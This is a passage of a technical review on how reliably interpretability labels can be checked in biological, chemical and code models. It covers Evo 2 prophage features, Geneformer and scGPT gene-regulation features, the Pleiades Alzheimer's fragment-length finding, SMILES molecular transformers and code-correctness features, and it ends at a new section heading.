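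The same study tested feature 19746 on all 80 genomes, which contain 386 verified prophages. In some genomes it fired cleanly on the prophages, while in others it fired noisily throughout or in unrelated places. After smoothing and filtering, it scored 0.636 on the Matthews correlation coefficient, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. A classifier that used Evo 2's full activations scored 0.680, and geNomad scored about 0.79. The feature therefore contains much of the information about prophages in Evo 2's activations, which supports the label on average. An auditor who had seen only the *E. coli* plot would not have expected the failures in other genomes.

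Lindsey and colleagues also checked whether the models relied on the overall proportion of G and C, which can differ between viral and bacterial DNA. When they shuffled each sequence so that only its composition remained, the classifiers' scores fell to between 0 and 0.13. Composition is therefore unlikely to explain much of the models' success, although they ran this test only on the classifiers, not on the feature itself.

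### Features that no search has named

Contrastive feature search finds only concepts that someone thought to look for, and only where annotations exist. The preprint's text labels eight of the dictionary's 32,768 features, and its figures show some more. Even 100 labeled features would be only 0.3% of the dictionary. Each search scores every feature, but the researchers look only at the few that rank highest for the concept they have chosen. A feature for something biologists have never described would rank low in every search, or would rank high for a related concept and get the wrong name.

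Goodfire met the same limit in later work with Mayo Clinic. In *Explaining 4.2 million genetic variants with state-of-the-art, interpretable predictions*, the researchers trained simple classifiers on Evo 2's activations to recognise known annotations, such as the places where cells cut out introns. They measured how much each human genetic variant changed the classifiers' predictions and had a language model explain the changes in writing. Another language model graded the explanations for 154 well-understood variants. They averaged 3.8 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for explanations written without Evo 2. Because these variants' effects are already known, the grades are weaker evidence about the explanations for the roughly 2 million variants in the collection whose effects are uncertain. Goodfire acknowledges that the classifiers can reveal only known mechanisms and suggests using SAEs to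 find unnamed ones.

Widening the list of concepts helps somewhat, especially if it includes things the model should not know. *Decode-gLM* describes SAEs for another DNA model, Nucleotide Transformer, whose developers had excluded viral genomes from its training data. The SAEs still had features for viral elements, including a cytomegalovirus element that boosts gene activity. The researchers traced these features to contamination in the reference databases. An auditor who searched only for concepts the training data was supposed to contain would not have looked for viruses. Someone still has to think of each concept on the list, though, and in a blood-test model for Alzheimer's disease, researchers had not expected the signal that mattered.

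### Counting the failures as well

The preprint presents concepts for which the search worked, so it is hard to tell how many others would have failed. Reporting mainly successes is common in genomics. Zhou, Huang and Li (2026), in *Position*, had a language model extract information from 3,575 genomics papers that used interpretability methods. Researchers used a single method in 86% of the papers, and in most papers they reported only one to three successes, usually without saying whether other attempts had failed.

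Zhou and colleagues tested five methods for finding the bases that matter most to a prediction, using three DNA models that predict where transcription factors bind. In one of the models, all five methods usually pointed to roughly the right place for CTCF, a factor with a long and distinctive binding site. For two other factors, which bind in DNA rich in G and C or in A and T, the highlighted bases almost never overlapped the true site. Even so, it was easy to find individual examples that looked convincing. The study did not test SAEs, but a handful of well-chosen SAE features could mislead in the same way.

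A benchmark avoids the problem by fixing the list of concepts and reporting every result. *Interpreting Genomic Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) does this for human DNA, with Evo 2 as the main case. In 42 of 55 tests, SAE features matched the annotated concept better than the model's raw activations did, and in 26 of those 42 the F1 score was above 0.7. SAEs from intermediate layers did best, which suggests that layer 26, where Goodfire first looked, may not be the best layer for human concepts. SAEs trained on several species and on longer stretches of DNA recovered more human concepts.

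These results are good evidence that SAE features are a better place to look than raw activations. But the SAE had no advantage in 13 tests, so the method is far from complete even for known biology. Because every concept in the benchmark comes from existing annotations, a high score also cannot show how much of the dictionary an auditor understands.

### What two models of gene activity do not know

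A fixed list of concepts can also show what a model lacks. Geneformer and scGPT are trained on records of gene activity in tens of millions of cells. In *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, Ihor Kendiukhov trained SAEs on every layer of both models and obtained 82,525 working features for Geneformer and 24,527 for scGPT.

Kendiukhov labelled the features using five databases of known gene groups. For each feature, a program took the 20 genes on which the feature was most active and checked whether they overlapped any known group more than expected by chance. At least one label was found for 52.4% of Geneformer's features and 31.0% of scGPT's. These shares are not comparable with the lower one Simon and Zou reported for a protein model, because a feature here needed only a significant overlap with one of many gene groups.

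Some labels had causal support. Kendiukhov switched off 50 richly labelled features in Geneformer, one at a time, and found that the effect on genes covered by the label was a median of 2.36 times the effect on all other genes. Features without labels may matter too. Of the features in Geneformer's first layer, 1.8% had close counterparts across four to ten layers. Only 3.7% of these persistent features had a label, compared with 59.6% of the short-lived ones. An auditor who kept only labelled features would discard nearly all the persistent ones without learning what they do.

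It is harder to tell whether the models have learned which genes control which others, because two genes can be active in the same cells either when one controls the other or when something else controls both. Kendiukhov used experiments in which biologists had turned down one gene at a time, and checked whether turning down a transcription factor changed the features in a way specific to the genes it is known to control. It did for only 3 of 48 factors. Because those SAEs had been trained on a single type of cell, Kendiukhov repeated the test with SAEs trained on several tissues. The number rose to 5 of 48, too small a change to mean much.

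Kendiukhov concludes that the models themselves lack most of this knowledge. The second test makes it unlikely that the SAEs' training data explains the result. But an SAE might also fail to isolate knowledge that the model has, and gaps in the record of which genes a factor controls could have hidden some correct responses. An earlier companion study supports the conclusion. It found that the attention patterns of the same two models also reflected which genes are active together and added no information about which genes control others.

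From the labels alone, an auditor could easily have concluded the opposite, that the model had learned how transcription factors work. One of the five databases lists these factors and the genes they control, and it supplied between 133 and 164 matches in each of Geneformer's first five layers. But genes under the same control tend to be active together, so a feature can get such a label just by tracking shared activity.

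## An unexpected signal in a model that detects Alzheimer's disease

An auditor can rank features by how much they contribute to the model's output and then work out what the top ones represent, rather than searching for a chosen concept as in contrastive feature search. Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* (January 2026) applies this approach to Pleiades, a model that reads fragments of DNA from blood. Pleiades detected Alzheimer's disease mostly from the length of the fragments. The auditors had expected it to rely mainly on methylation, a chemical marking on DNA.

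### What a DNA fragment in blood can reveal

When cells die, some of their DNA enters the bloodstream in short pieces called cell-free DNA. Most of it comes from white blood cells, but damaged tissues contribute too, possibly including the brain. A fragment's methylation and length are better clues to which tissue it came from than the order of its bases, which is of little help because nearly all of a person's cells have the same genome.

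Methylation attaches a small chemical group, the methyl group, to some of the C bases in DNA. It doesn't change the sequence, but it helps determine which genes a cell uses, so neurons and white blood cells have different methylation patterns. A fragment with a neuron's pattern probably came from a neuron, and an unusually large number of these fragments could mean that neurons are dying.

A fragment's length depends partly on how the cell packed its DNA. About 147 base pairs wrap around each protein spool to form a nucleosome, and another 20 or so link it to the next. Enzymes in a dying cell tend to cut the DNA between nucleosomes, so the most common fragment is about 167 base pairs long. Looser packing or a different kind of cell death can change fragment lengths, which cancer researchers already use to look for tumours.

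Prima Mente, a company that uses AI to study brain diseases, trained Pleiades on 1.9 trillion tokens of human DNA, each representing either a base or a methyl group. To detect Alzheimer's, the company added a classifier that combines a person's DNA fragments within each region of the genome and then combines the regions. It trained the classifier on blood from 81 people in an Oxford University study. About half had an Alzheimer's diagnosis, and the patients and controls were similar in age and sex.

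### Ranking features before naming them

The auditors began with probes for known properties. In the last layer of Pleiades, the probes recovered a fragment's methylation and length accurately, and its position in the genome less accurately. A probe shows that information is present but not whether the disease classifier uses it, so methylation could still have been the main signal.

They then trained an SAE on the same layer and ranked its features by attribution. Nine features accounted for most of the disease classifier's performance, and all nine correlated strongly with fragment length.

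A feature can be strongly active but have little effect on the output. In an invented example, a methylation feature has an average strength of 4, and each unit adds 0.01 to the disease score, so switching it off would lower the score by about 0.04. A length feature has an average strength of only 0.5, but each unit adds 0.8, so switching it off would lower the score by about 0.4. An auditor looking for methylation would find the first feature and might stop there. Attribution would rank the length feature ten times higher, even if nobody knew yet what it represented.

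The auditor's expectations can still affect the next step, naming the top features. The researchers could recognise length because it is easy to measure for every fragment. A feature that tracked an unfamiliar property would still have ranked highly, but the researchers might have left it unnamed or named it after a familiar property that correlates with it. Such misnaming could have happened here to some extent. According to Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Circulating Cell-free DNA Fragmentomics Detection and Beyond*, fragments with less methylation are generally shorter, so a feature that tracks one property will partly track the other. Comparing fragments of equal length but different methylation would help separate the two.

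Delisle and Tan found that rankings of this kind are unstable, but this is less of a problem here because the Pleiades result depends on a property that all nine features share, not on any one feature. A strong signal can still hide weaker ones, however. Goodfire's *How we identified a novel class of biomarkers for Alzheimer’s detection* mentions that the team switched off the main signals to look for subtler contributions, but gives no results.

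### A classifier built on length alone

If fragment length carries information about the disease, a much simpler classifier should be able to use it. The researchers computed seven measures of length, such as the average and the share of fragments shorter than 147 base pairs, in each of 354 regions. This gave $7 \times 354 = 2{,}478$ candidate measurements per person, far too many for 81 people. They resampled the training group 100 times and kept the measurements that their selection procedure chose in at least 90 of the resamples. They put the eleven that remained into a logistic regression, which adds them up with fixed weights and converts the sum into a probability.

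Resampling removes measurements that depend on a few unusual people. It is less effective against patterns that arise by chance in the whole group, because each resample contains, on average, about 63% of the same 81 people. Testing for those patterns requires new people, and the researchers used 25 from another cohort, OPTIMA. That cohort differed in age and in how doctors made the diagnosis, and possibly in how staff collected and sequenced the samples.

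The researchers based the length ranges on both biology and the model. When they reduced the activations to three dimensions, fragments of increasing length traced a U-shaped curve. They looked for places where its curvature changed, because the model might encode some lengths more precisely than others. But they describe 167 base pairs as a minimum of curvature in one passage and a peak in another, so the curve is weak evidence that the model treats this length specially. Even so, 147 and 167 would be sensible boundaries on biological grounds.

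### What 25 people can show

The scores below are AUROCs (areas under the receiver operating characteristic curve). An AUROC is the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen patient above a randomly chosen control, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1. The first six rows are for the OPTIMA cohort.

| Classifier | AUROC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
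| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Cell type of origin | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| Length and methylation | 0.84 | 0.67 to 0.99 |
| Length and cell type | 0.83 | 0.65 to 0.96 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |
| Final classifier, on Parkinson's disease | 0.51 | 0.41 to 0.62 |

The intervals are wide because a single person can change the AUROC substantially. If 12 of the 25 people had Alzheimer's, there would be $12 \times 13 = 156$ patient-control pairs. Moving one patient from the top of the ranking to the bottom would reverse 13 of those pairs and lower the AUROC by 0.08.

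The interval for fragment length excludes 0.5, so length probably carries some information about who has the disease in this cohort. The intervals for methylation and cell type include 0.5 but also reach 0.79 and 0.78, so based on these results, methylation could be useless or as good as length.

Overlapping intervals do not prove that two classifiers are equally good, either. The comparison depends on the uncertainty in the difference between their scores, here $0.78 - 0.55 = 0.23$. The widths of the two intervals imply standard errors of about 0.10 and 0.13. If the errors were independent, the 95% interval for the difference would be roughly

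$$0.23 \pm 1.96\sqrt{0.10^2 + 0.13^2} \approx 0.23 \pm 0.32$$

or −0.09 to 0.55. Both classifiers scored the same 25 people, so their errors may not be independent, and a better calculation would resample the people and recompute the difference each time. Still, this rough version suggests that length is the better guess, not that it has beaten methylation. The evidence that combining the signals helps is weaker still. Goodfire calls the other signals "additive", but the gain from 0.78 to 0.84 is less than the effect of moving one patient in the example above.

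The simple classifier also can't prove that the auditors have explained Pleiades. Decoding Bio's newsletter *BioByte 146* gives the full model's AUROC as 0.82, close to the score for length alone. But two classifiers with similar scores can misclassify different people, and the two scores may come from different test groups. The attribution result is better evidence of what Pleiades uses.

### What the specialists had already decided

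Pleiades's disease classifier received only fragments from regions where methylation differs between cell types relevant to Alzheimer's, rather than fragments from the whole genome. Specialists had to know which cell types and regions those were. The attribution could therefore reveal an unexpected property of the fragments, but not an unexpected region of the genome.

This selection also makes the result harder to interpret. If more DNA than usual comes from a cell type with little methylation in one of these regions, the average fragment there may well become shorter, so the length classifier would partly be detecting a change in the mix of cells. The methylation and cell-type classifiers should detect such a change more directly, and they scored near chance. But with only 25 people, their failure is not strong evidence against this explanation.

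How surprising the result seems also depends on which literature the reader knows. Goodfire wrote that earlier research had linked Alzheimer's to methylation but not to fragment length. But Liu and colleagues' review, published four months earlier, describes an exploratory study in which patients and healthy older people had similar total amounts of cell-free DNA, but patients had less at the fragment-length peaks near 166 and 500 base pairs. A specialist in cell-free DNA might have included length as a candidate from the start. The auditors did not, but ranking by attribution made up for that, which is useful even if the signal was less novel than they thought.

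*Advancing Personalized Medicine in Alzheimer's Disease* (Macías, Alba-Linares and colleagues, 2025) compared 35 patients with 35 controls and found median fragment lengths of 167 and 165 base pairs, a difference well within chance. This doesn't contradict Goodfire's result, because lengths could differ in particular regions without changing the overall median. The study's methylation results were also weak, as no single site remained significant after correction for the number of sites tested.

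### Disease or sample handling

Goodfire's *Life Sciences* page calls the Pleiades result "the first major finding in the natural sciences" to come from reverse-engineering a foundation model. The research report is more careful, acknowledging that interpretability can identify what drives a model's predictions, but not whether that reflects the disease or how the data was collected. A classifier that had learned to recognise how a clinic stores blood would pass the same audit, and attribution would correctly show that it relied on fragment length.

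This is a realistic worry, because handling affects fragment length. Markus, Contente-Cuomo and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluation of pre-analytical factors affecting plasma DNA analysis*, examined 219 samples, mostly from cancer patients. Short fragments made up a median of 91.1% of the DNA in promptly processed plasma but 82.5% in archived plasma, probably because blood cells had broken open and released long DNA. The DNA extraction kit mattered as well. Liu and colleagues describe a study in which the share of short fragments rose half an hour after a meal and had fallen again by two hours. In *A standardized framework for robust fragmentomic feature extraction*, fragment measurements from healthy people in several studies clustered by study and laboratory kit, but not obviously by age or sex.

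Careful procedures can reduce these effects. In 23 healthy volunteers, Markus and colleagues found no significant difference in fragment size between blood processed within an hour and blood kept for up to three days in tubes with a preservative.

Goodfire tried to limit such effects by replacing each measurement with its rank among the same person's regions. For example, if the average fragment lengths in three regions are 160, 165 and 170 base pairs, their ranks are 1, 2 and 3. If sample handling lengthens every fragment by five base pairs, the ranks stay the same. But if handling raises only the first region's average to 172, the ranks become 3, 1 and 2, which could lead the classifier to wrongly detect disease.

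The test on OPTIMA gives some further protection against handling artefacts. A difference in handling in the training group would carry over only if it also separated patients from controls in OPTIMA, and in the same direction. That could happen if, for example, both studies drew patients' blood in a memory clinic and controls' blood elsewhere. The model's failure on Parkinson's disease suggests that the signal is not common to all neurodegeneration, but it doesn't rule out an artefact specific to the Alzheimer's samples. Other illnesses could also confound the result. Cui, Du and colleagues (2020), in *The Length and Distribution of Plasma Cell-Free DNA Fragments in Stroke Patients*, reported altered fragment lengths after stroke, which is common in the same age group.

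Macías and colleagues show how specialists can track down a problem like this. Their statistical analysis found a large source of variation that they could not identify. They suspected the DNA itself and measured it again with a kit that could detect much longer pieces, a choice that required knowing how laboratories prepare blood. About half of the samples contained long DNA that did not belong in cell-free DNA. It made up 55% of the total in patients and 42% in controls, a difference just short of significance ($p = 0.07$), and samples with more of it had higher methylation. The researchers adjusted all their later analyses for it.

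Goodfire said in January 2026 that validation in larger cohorts was under way, but no results appear to have been published by early December. The trade magazine GEN reports that Prima Mente is using Pleiades in a clinical study at 15 UK sites to help classify patients with suspected neurodegenerative disease. If the sites handle blood differently, comparing the model's scores across sites for patients with the same diagnosis would be one way to find out how much of the signal comes from handling.

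## Molecules and program code, where software can check a label

Finding out whether Pleiades detects Alzheimer's disease or the effects of how blood samples were handled requires new samples, but software can settle many questions about a molecule or a computer program in a fraction of a second. A chemistry toolkit can count the bonds on an atom, and a set of tests can expose a faulty program. An auditor who knows little chemistry or cannot read Java can use such software to check a feature's label, if the label makes a claim the software can test.

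### How a molecule becomes a string

Varadi, Marosi and Antal (2025), in *Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers*, audited a small model, with six layers and 25 million parameters, that generates drug-like molecules one symbol at a time. It was trained on about 244 million molecules in SMILES, a notation that writes a molecule as a line of text. A capital C stands for a carbon atom in a chain, a lowercase c for a carbon in an aromatic ring such as benzene, and O for oxygen. Parentheses enclose a side branch, and a pair of matching digits marks two atoms that bond to close a ring. The notation usually omits hydrogen.

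Tyrosol, a compound found in olive oil, is written `OCCc1ccc(O)cc1`. From left to right, the string represents an oxygen, two chain carbons and a ring of six carbons, with the digit 1 marking where the ring starts and closes. The `(O)` is a second oxygen, attached to the ring opposite the chain.

Such strings are easy to misread. Varadi and colleagues introduce the notation with `C1CCCC1`, which they call cyclohexane, but the string has five carbons, not six, so it is cyclopentane. Checking it with a toolkit such as RDKit, which they used to prepare their training data, would have revealed the error.

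### Circuits that keep a molecule valid

A valid string closes every ring and parenthesis and gives no atom too many bonds. Software can check all of this, so the researchers switched off individual attention heads, had the model write 10,000 molecules each time and counted the valid ones. Attention heads are the components that let a model draw on earlier tokens while it processes the current one.

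| Head switched off | Attention on the matching opening symbol | Valid molecules |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | about 100% |
| Random head (average of ten) | – | 90.3% |
| Layer 2, head 7 (rings) | 30.7% | 79.6% |
| Layer 1, head 2 (rings) | 3.3% | 25.4% |
| Layer 2, head 3 (branches) | 49.0% | 63.7% |

Head 7 of layer 2 attends to the digit that opened a ring, so an auditor who looked only at attention patterns would pick it as the head that handles rings. But the model can barely write a valid molecule without head 2 of layer 1, which hardly attends to that digit. Varadi and colleagues conclude that head 2 drives the choice of the closing digit. The validity count alone can't establish this, because removing a head with a more general role would also make many strings invalid. Their finding that removing head 2 hurt the prediction of ring digits far more than that of control tokens is better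 evidence. As a further check, a toolkit could also sort the invalid strings by type of error.

The researchers next looked for valence, the number of bonds an atom can form (four for carbon, two for oxygen). For every atom, they calculated how many more bonds it could form and trained a probe to predict this number from the activations. The probe was right 81.4% of the time at the lowest layer and 99.1% at layer 3. These labels come from arithmetic, so they have none of the gaps found in Swiss-Prot labels.

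It is less clear whether the model uses this information in the form the probe found. Adding the probe's direction to the activations made double and triple bonds more likely, as the label predicts. But at the greatest strength reported, the score for a triple bond rose by only 0.047, which makes it about 5% more likely relative to a token whose score stays the same. The model's output rarely changed.

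### Checking a fragment label by hand

To find SAE features for chemical groups, Varadi and colleagues used SMARTS, a search language for pieces of molecules. The query `cO`, for instance, finds an oxygen attached to an aromatic carbon. A program locates the matching tokens in each string and compares the feature's average strength inside the fragment, $\mu_{\text{in}}$, with its average outside, $\mu_{\text{out}}$:

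$$\text{score} = \frac{\mu_{\text{in}} - \mu_{\text{out}}}{\sigma}\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the feature's strength over the whole string, and $p$ is the share of tokens that belong to the fragment. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the score is the ordinary correlation between the feature's strength and a marker that is 1 inside the fragment and 0 outside, so a perfect detector scores 1.

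Suppose a feature has the label "oxygen attached to an aromatic ring". Tyrosol is a good test because it has one oxygen on the chain and one on the ring. If the label is right, the feature should fire on the oxygen in parentheses, which follows a lowercase c (an aromatic carbon), but not on the oxygen at the start of the string, which is next to a capital C (a non-aromatic carbon). A feature that fires only on the ring oxygen scores 1.

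A feature that responds to any oxygen might fire with strength 2 on both. The string has 14 tokens, and the label covers one of them, so $\mu_{\text{in}} = 2$, $\mu_{\text{out}} = 2/13$ and $\sigma \approx 0.70$:

$$\frac{2 - 0.154}{0.70} \times \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{14}\cdot\tfrac{13}{14}} \approx 0.68$$

On `Cc1ccc(O)cc1`, which has only a ring oxygen, both features would score 1. The auditor therefore needs to test the label on molecules with both kinds of oxygen, which serve as hard negatives. A toolkit can find them in a collection of millions, but only after the auditor has thought of "any oxygen" as an alternative label.

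The toolkit also uses the whole molecule, while the model reads from left to right. Tyrosol can also be written as `Oc1ccc(CCO)cc1`, starting with the oxygen attached to the ring. At that token the model has processed only an O, so no feature could detect the ring, but the toolkit would still count a miss. Varadi and colleagues present a feature that fits this pattern. It fires on urea groups, in which a carbon sits between two nitrogens, but only on the second nitrogen, where the group first becomes recognisable.

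### Scores for 31 fragments

For each of 31 fragments, the researchers report the score of the best SAE feature at layer 3. The scores range from 0.46 for chlorine on an aromatic ring to 0.07 for aldehydes. In their results, SAE features beat the alternatives on only 25 of the 31 fragments, although they write that SAE features do so "consistently". For amides, the best SAE feature scored 0.22, while the best direction in a random rotation of the activations scored 0.49. The unrotated activations scored 0.00 on every fragment, which is hard to reconcile with the 0.49 unless the researchers processed the two baselines differently. The comparison deserves little weight until someone explains the discrepancy.

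The best score is 0.42 for both fluorine on a ring and fluorine on a chain, which a single feature for fluorine in general might produce. But Varadi and colleagues show a feature that responds strongly to ring fluorine and much less to chain fluorine. That contrast supports the feature's label better than the score does, though the example is hand-picked.

They also respelled molecules by starting from a different atom, which resembles Karne's switch between Serbian alphabets. Software can guarantee that the new string describes the same molecule. At the lowest layer, the sets of features that fired on the original and respelled strings overlapped almost completely (0.94 to 0.99 on the Jaccard index). At the top layer, the overlap was 0.60 for the smallest SAE and 0.22 for the largest. Many top-layer features depend on how the string is written, so a label that names a chemical group is at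 best incomplete. Some of this dependence is unavoidable in a model that reads from left to right. The model had also trained on only one standard spelling per molecule, so the respelled strings were unfamiliar.

### Two programs that differ in one character

*Why Code, Why Now* (2026) explains that most programming languages have a parser, a fixed procedure that determines whether a text is a valid program. A compiler catches further errors, such as a variable that nobody declared. Neither can check whether the program does what its author wanted. Tests can partly check this by running the program on chosen inputs and comparing the results with the expected ones.

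These two Python functions count how many students passed an exam:

```python
def passed(scores, mark):
    return sum(s >= mark for s in scores)

def passed(scores, mark):
    return sum(s > mark for s in scores)
```

A program that counts passing scores might compare each score with the pass mark using `>=` or `>`. Both versions run without errors, but if a score equal to the pass mark counts as a pass, the version with `>` has a bug. Testing them with scores of 40, 55 and 70 and a pass mark of 50 doesn't reveal the bug, because both return 2. With scores of 40, 50 and 70, the correct version returns 2 and the faulty one returns 1. *LongHarness Bench* (2026), which asks AI systems to find equivalent programs in a large collection, includes a similar pair and warns that passing the same tests does not prove two programs equivalent.

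Now suppose a feature fires at the end of the faulty version and not at the end of the correct one. It might represent the bug, or it might only respond to a strict comparison sign (`>` or `<` without `=`). Two more versions, equivalent to the originals for whole-number scores, separate the explanations:

| Condition | Result for 40, 50, 70 | If the feature represents the bug | If it responds to a strict sign |
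|---|---|---|---|
| `s >= mark` | 2 | silent | silent |
| `s > mark` | 1 | fires | fires |
| `not s < mark` | 2 | silent | fires |
| `s >= mark + 1` | 1 | fires | silent |

An auditor who can't read Python could run all four versions and compare the firing with the results, but would need someone who can read it to supply the rival explanation and the extra versions.

Auditors can also keep the code the same and change the instructions so that students must score more than the mark. The correct version then becomes faulty, and the faulty version becomes correct. A feature that represents correctness should change its response to each version, but one that responds to odd-looking code should not.

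### A feature that flagged nearly every program

In 2024, Templeton and colleagues described a feature of Claude 3 Sonnet that fired on mistakes in code, such as mistyped variable names, in several programming languages but not on typos in English prose. Tahimic and Cheng (2025) searched for such features systematically in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*. They had Gemma 2 2B write solutions to short Python problems and counted a solution as correct if it passed all three of the problem's tests. They then identified the sparse autoencoder features, across all 26 layers, whose strength differed most between problems the model solved and problems it failed.

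The researchers' best feature for predicting failure had an F1 of 0.821, and they suggest using it as an alarm for developers. The percentages they report fit a test set of 388 problems, of which the model failed 272. By that count, the feature flagged 381 problems, including 268 of the failures. But because most of the programs failed, a rule that flags everything would also get a high F1, as in the earlier example of bacterial DNA. It would score about 0.824, slightly better than the feature. The feature's AUROC, which doesn't reward flagging everything, was only about 0.6. Its F1 rose to 0.986 when the researchers made the model's choice of words more random. They take this as a sign of robustness, but if more programs fail, the F1 of the rule that flags everything also rises.

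Amplifying another feature, one associated with correct code, repaired 11 of the 272 failed programs and broke 17 of the 116 correct ones.

Tahimic and Cheng read the features at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any code. At that point there is no bug to detect, so a feature can at most predict that the model will fail. Such predictions can work well. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), a probe on another model predicted success from the prompt with an AUROC of 0.842, even after any linear effect of prompt length was removed. A feature that predicts failure could help decide which programs to test first, but "code error" would be the wrong label for it.

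Comparing several attempts at the same problem helps separate the detection of faulty programs from the detection of hard problems. Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, made this comparison with two larger models. They trained several kinds of predictor on programs in Python, C++ or Java and tested them on programs in another of the three languages. The AUROCs ranged from 0.67 to 0.81 across all problems but fell to between 0.58 and 0.64 among attempts at the same problem, so much of the predictors' apparent ability to detect correctness came from detecting which problems were hard for the model.

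### Thousands of bugs made to order

Even a correct and an incorrect attempt at the same problem differ in much more than the bug. One failed attempt at a standard exercise steps through the odd positions of a list instead of the even ones, but it also uses a loop and different variable names, while the reference solution is a single expression. A probe could learn any of these differences. Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026) therefore made pairs like the exam functions above for *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*.

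The researchers used a program to make one small change to a correct solution, such as replacing `==` with `!=`, and then ran the benchmark's tests on the result. They kept only the altered programs, or mutants, that failed: 27,928 for BigCodeBench, whose tasks call outside libraries, and 4,566 for HumanEval, a set of short self-contained exercises. For some experiments, a language model also rewrote mutants in a different style, and the researchers kept a rewrite only if it failed in the same way as the original. This controls for style, much as the last two rows of the exam table control for the comparison sign.

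They looked for a direction in the activations of four language models, three of them specialised for code, and not for an SAE feature. The direction is the average activation on correct programs minus the average on faulty ones,

$$\mathbf{v} = \bar{\mathbf{x}}_{\text{correct}} - \bar{\mathbf{x}}_{\text{faulty}}$$

and a program scores higher the further its activation points along $\mathbf{v}$. For comparison, they built a second direction from ordinary failed attempts by language models. In the last two columns below, the direction had to pick the correct program out of four candidates that had not been made by mutation, so guessing would score 25%.

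| Benchmark | Mutant direction, new mutants | Mutant direction, ordinary candidates | Ordinary direction, ordinary candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench | 83.3% | 19.6% | 56.7% |
| HumanEval | 71.6% | 47.6% | 52.8% |

On BigCodeBench, the direction that recognised mutants so well did worse than guessing on ordinary candidates. Adding the rewritten mutants left the figure at 19.0%, so variable names and layout are unlikely to be the cause. The choice of layer was part of the problem. When the researchers chose the layer using ordinary candidates, the figure rose to 32.9%, still far below 56.7%.

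Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that telling a program from a damaged copy of itself is a different task from judging an independent attempt. They also concede that random edits may not resemble the mistakes people and models make. Either way, an auditor who relied on the 83.3% would have wrongly labeled a direction "code correctness", even though the tests had confirmed that every mutant was faulty.

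Models register small faults to some extent. For a code model, *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.670 and 0.692 for telling passing programs from failing ones that differed by edits such as changing `<` to `<=`.

Real bugs and their repairs would make more natural pairs. Melo, Mamede and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful for Java Function Bug Detection?*, compared Java functions before and after a repair and trained classifiers on the SAE features that changed most. The best F1 scores were 0.89 on a collection of 90 real bugs, 0.76 on another of 488, and 0.67 on 162 deliberately inserted bugs. Half of the functions were faulty, so calling every function faulty would also score 0.67. The 0.89 score was measured on about 36 test functions.

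One example is a function that builds a database address and adds a slash even when no database name follows. A GPT-2 feature fires where the function joins the pieces of the address. The repaired function moves the slash but still joins the same pieces, so the label "joining strings" describes this firing as well as "bug" does.

Tests also can't show which line is at fault. In *CodeCircuit*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used attribution graphs, which trace how features contribute to an output, to predict whether individual lines were correct. They took their reference labels from GPT-4o, so their scores measure agreement with another language model, which may misjudge lines. Mutants don't have this problem, because the program that inserts the fault records its location.

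### Security flaws and programming languages

A test can show that a function has a particular security flaw, but no set of tests can show that it has none. Auditors therefore depend again on curated datasets, whose label accuracy varies widely. *Dissecting the Black Box* (Al Atiiq, Zhou and Gehrmann, 2026) reports that labels were 24–60% accurate in earlier datasets and 86–92% accurate in the newer PrimeVul. One model's F1 fell from 68% on an older dataset to 3% on PrimeVul.

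Al Atiiq and colleagues studied how Gemma 2 2B classified 472 C and C++ functions from PrimeVul, half of them flawed. The attention heads that differed most between the two groups all focused more sharply on the safe functions. The researchers call these heads "safety detectors" and suggest that the model classifies a function as flawed when it detects no protective patterns, such as a check on the size of an input.

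Length could explain this too. Across the layers, the researchers counted roughly 25,000 to 220,000 active units for flawed functions and 5,000 to 15,000 for safe ones. One activation in this model has only 2,304 numbers, so the counts presumably add up over tokens, which suggests that the flawed functions were much longer. Attention tends to spread more thinly over a longer text, so a "safety detector" might be detecting short functions. Comparing each flawed function with its own repaired version would keep the length nearly constant. Switching off parts of the model reduced its detection of flaws, from 100% to 6% for layer 11, but this shows only that the layer matters, not what it responds to. Detecting a flaw also doesn't stop a model from writing one. *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) finds that code models often represent a flaw internally while they produce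 the insecure code.

Labels for programming languages look easier to check, since a parser can usually confirm which language a text is in. *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* (2025) compared C++, Java, Python, Go and JavaScript in two models and reports neurons specialised for single languages. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) found such neurons in Llama 3.1 for most languages but not for Java or C#, which closely resemble other languages. The choice of languages may explain the difference. A neuron that responds to both Java and C# looks specific to Java if the comparison leaves out C#, and an auditor would need to know that the two languages are similar to think of including C#.

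### Where the software stops

A chemistry toolkit can check whether a string is valid, how many more bonds an atom can form, where a fragment lies and whether two strings describe the same molecule, but not whether anyone could make the molecule, whether a planned reaction would give a useful yield or whether the product would remain stable in storage. Some programs estimate how easy a molecule is to make, but a chemist may know that a particular step fails in practice. Checking a label such as "easy to synthesise" would therefore require a chemist, and checking "binds to this protein" would require a laboratory test.

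The auditor also has to write the right query. Ketones and amides both contain a carbon with a double bond to oxygen, but in a ketone that carbon is also bonded to two other carbons, while in an amide at least one of those neighbours is nitrogen. An auditor who searched for ketones with the query `C=O` would also match amides and several other groups, and the software would confirm a wrong label without warning.

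The purpose of code is the hardest thing about it to check. *Do Code Language Models Follow Tests?* (2026) presents 20 kinds of task whose descriptions leave a rule open, such as whether to include values equal to a threshold. Each has two reference programs that follow different rules, and either could be right. The exam functions have the same problem: if the school has never said whether a score of exactly 50 is a pass, no test can show which version has the bug. An auditor who copies the expected results from one of the programs will find that program correct.

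## Pathologists and other clinicians naming features

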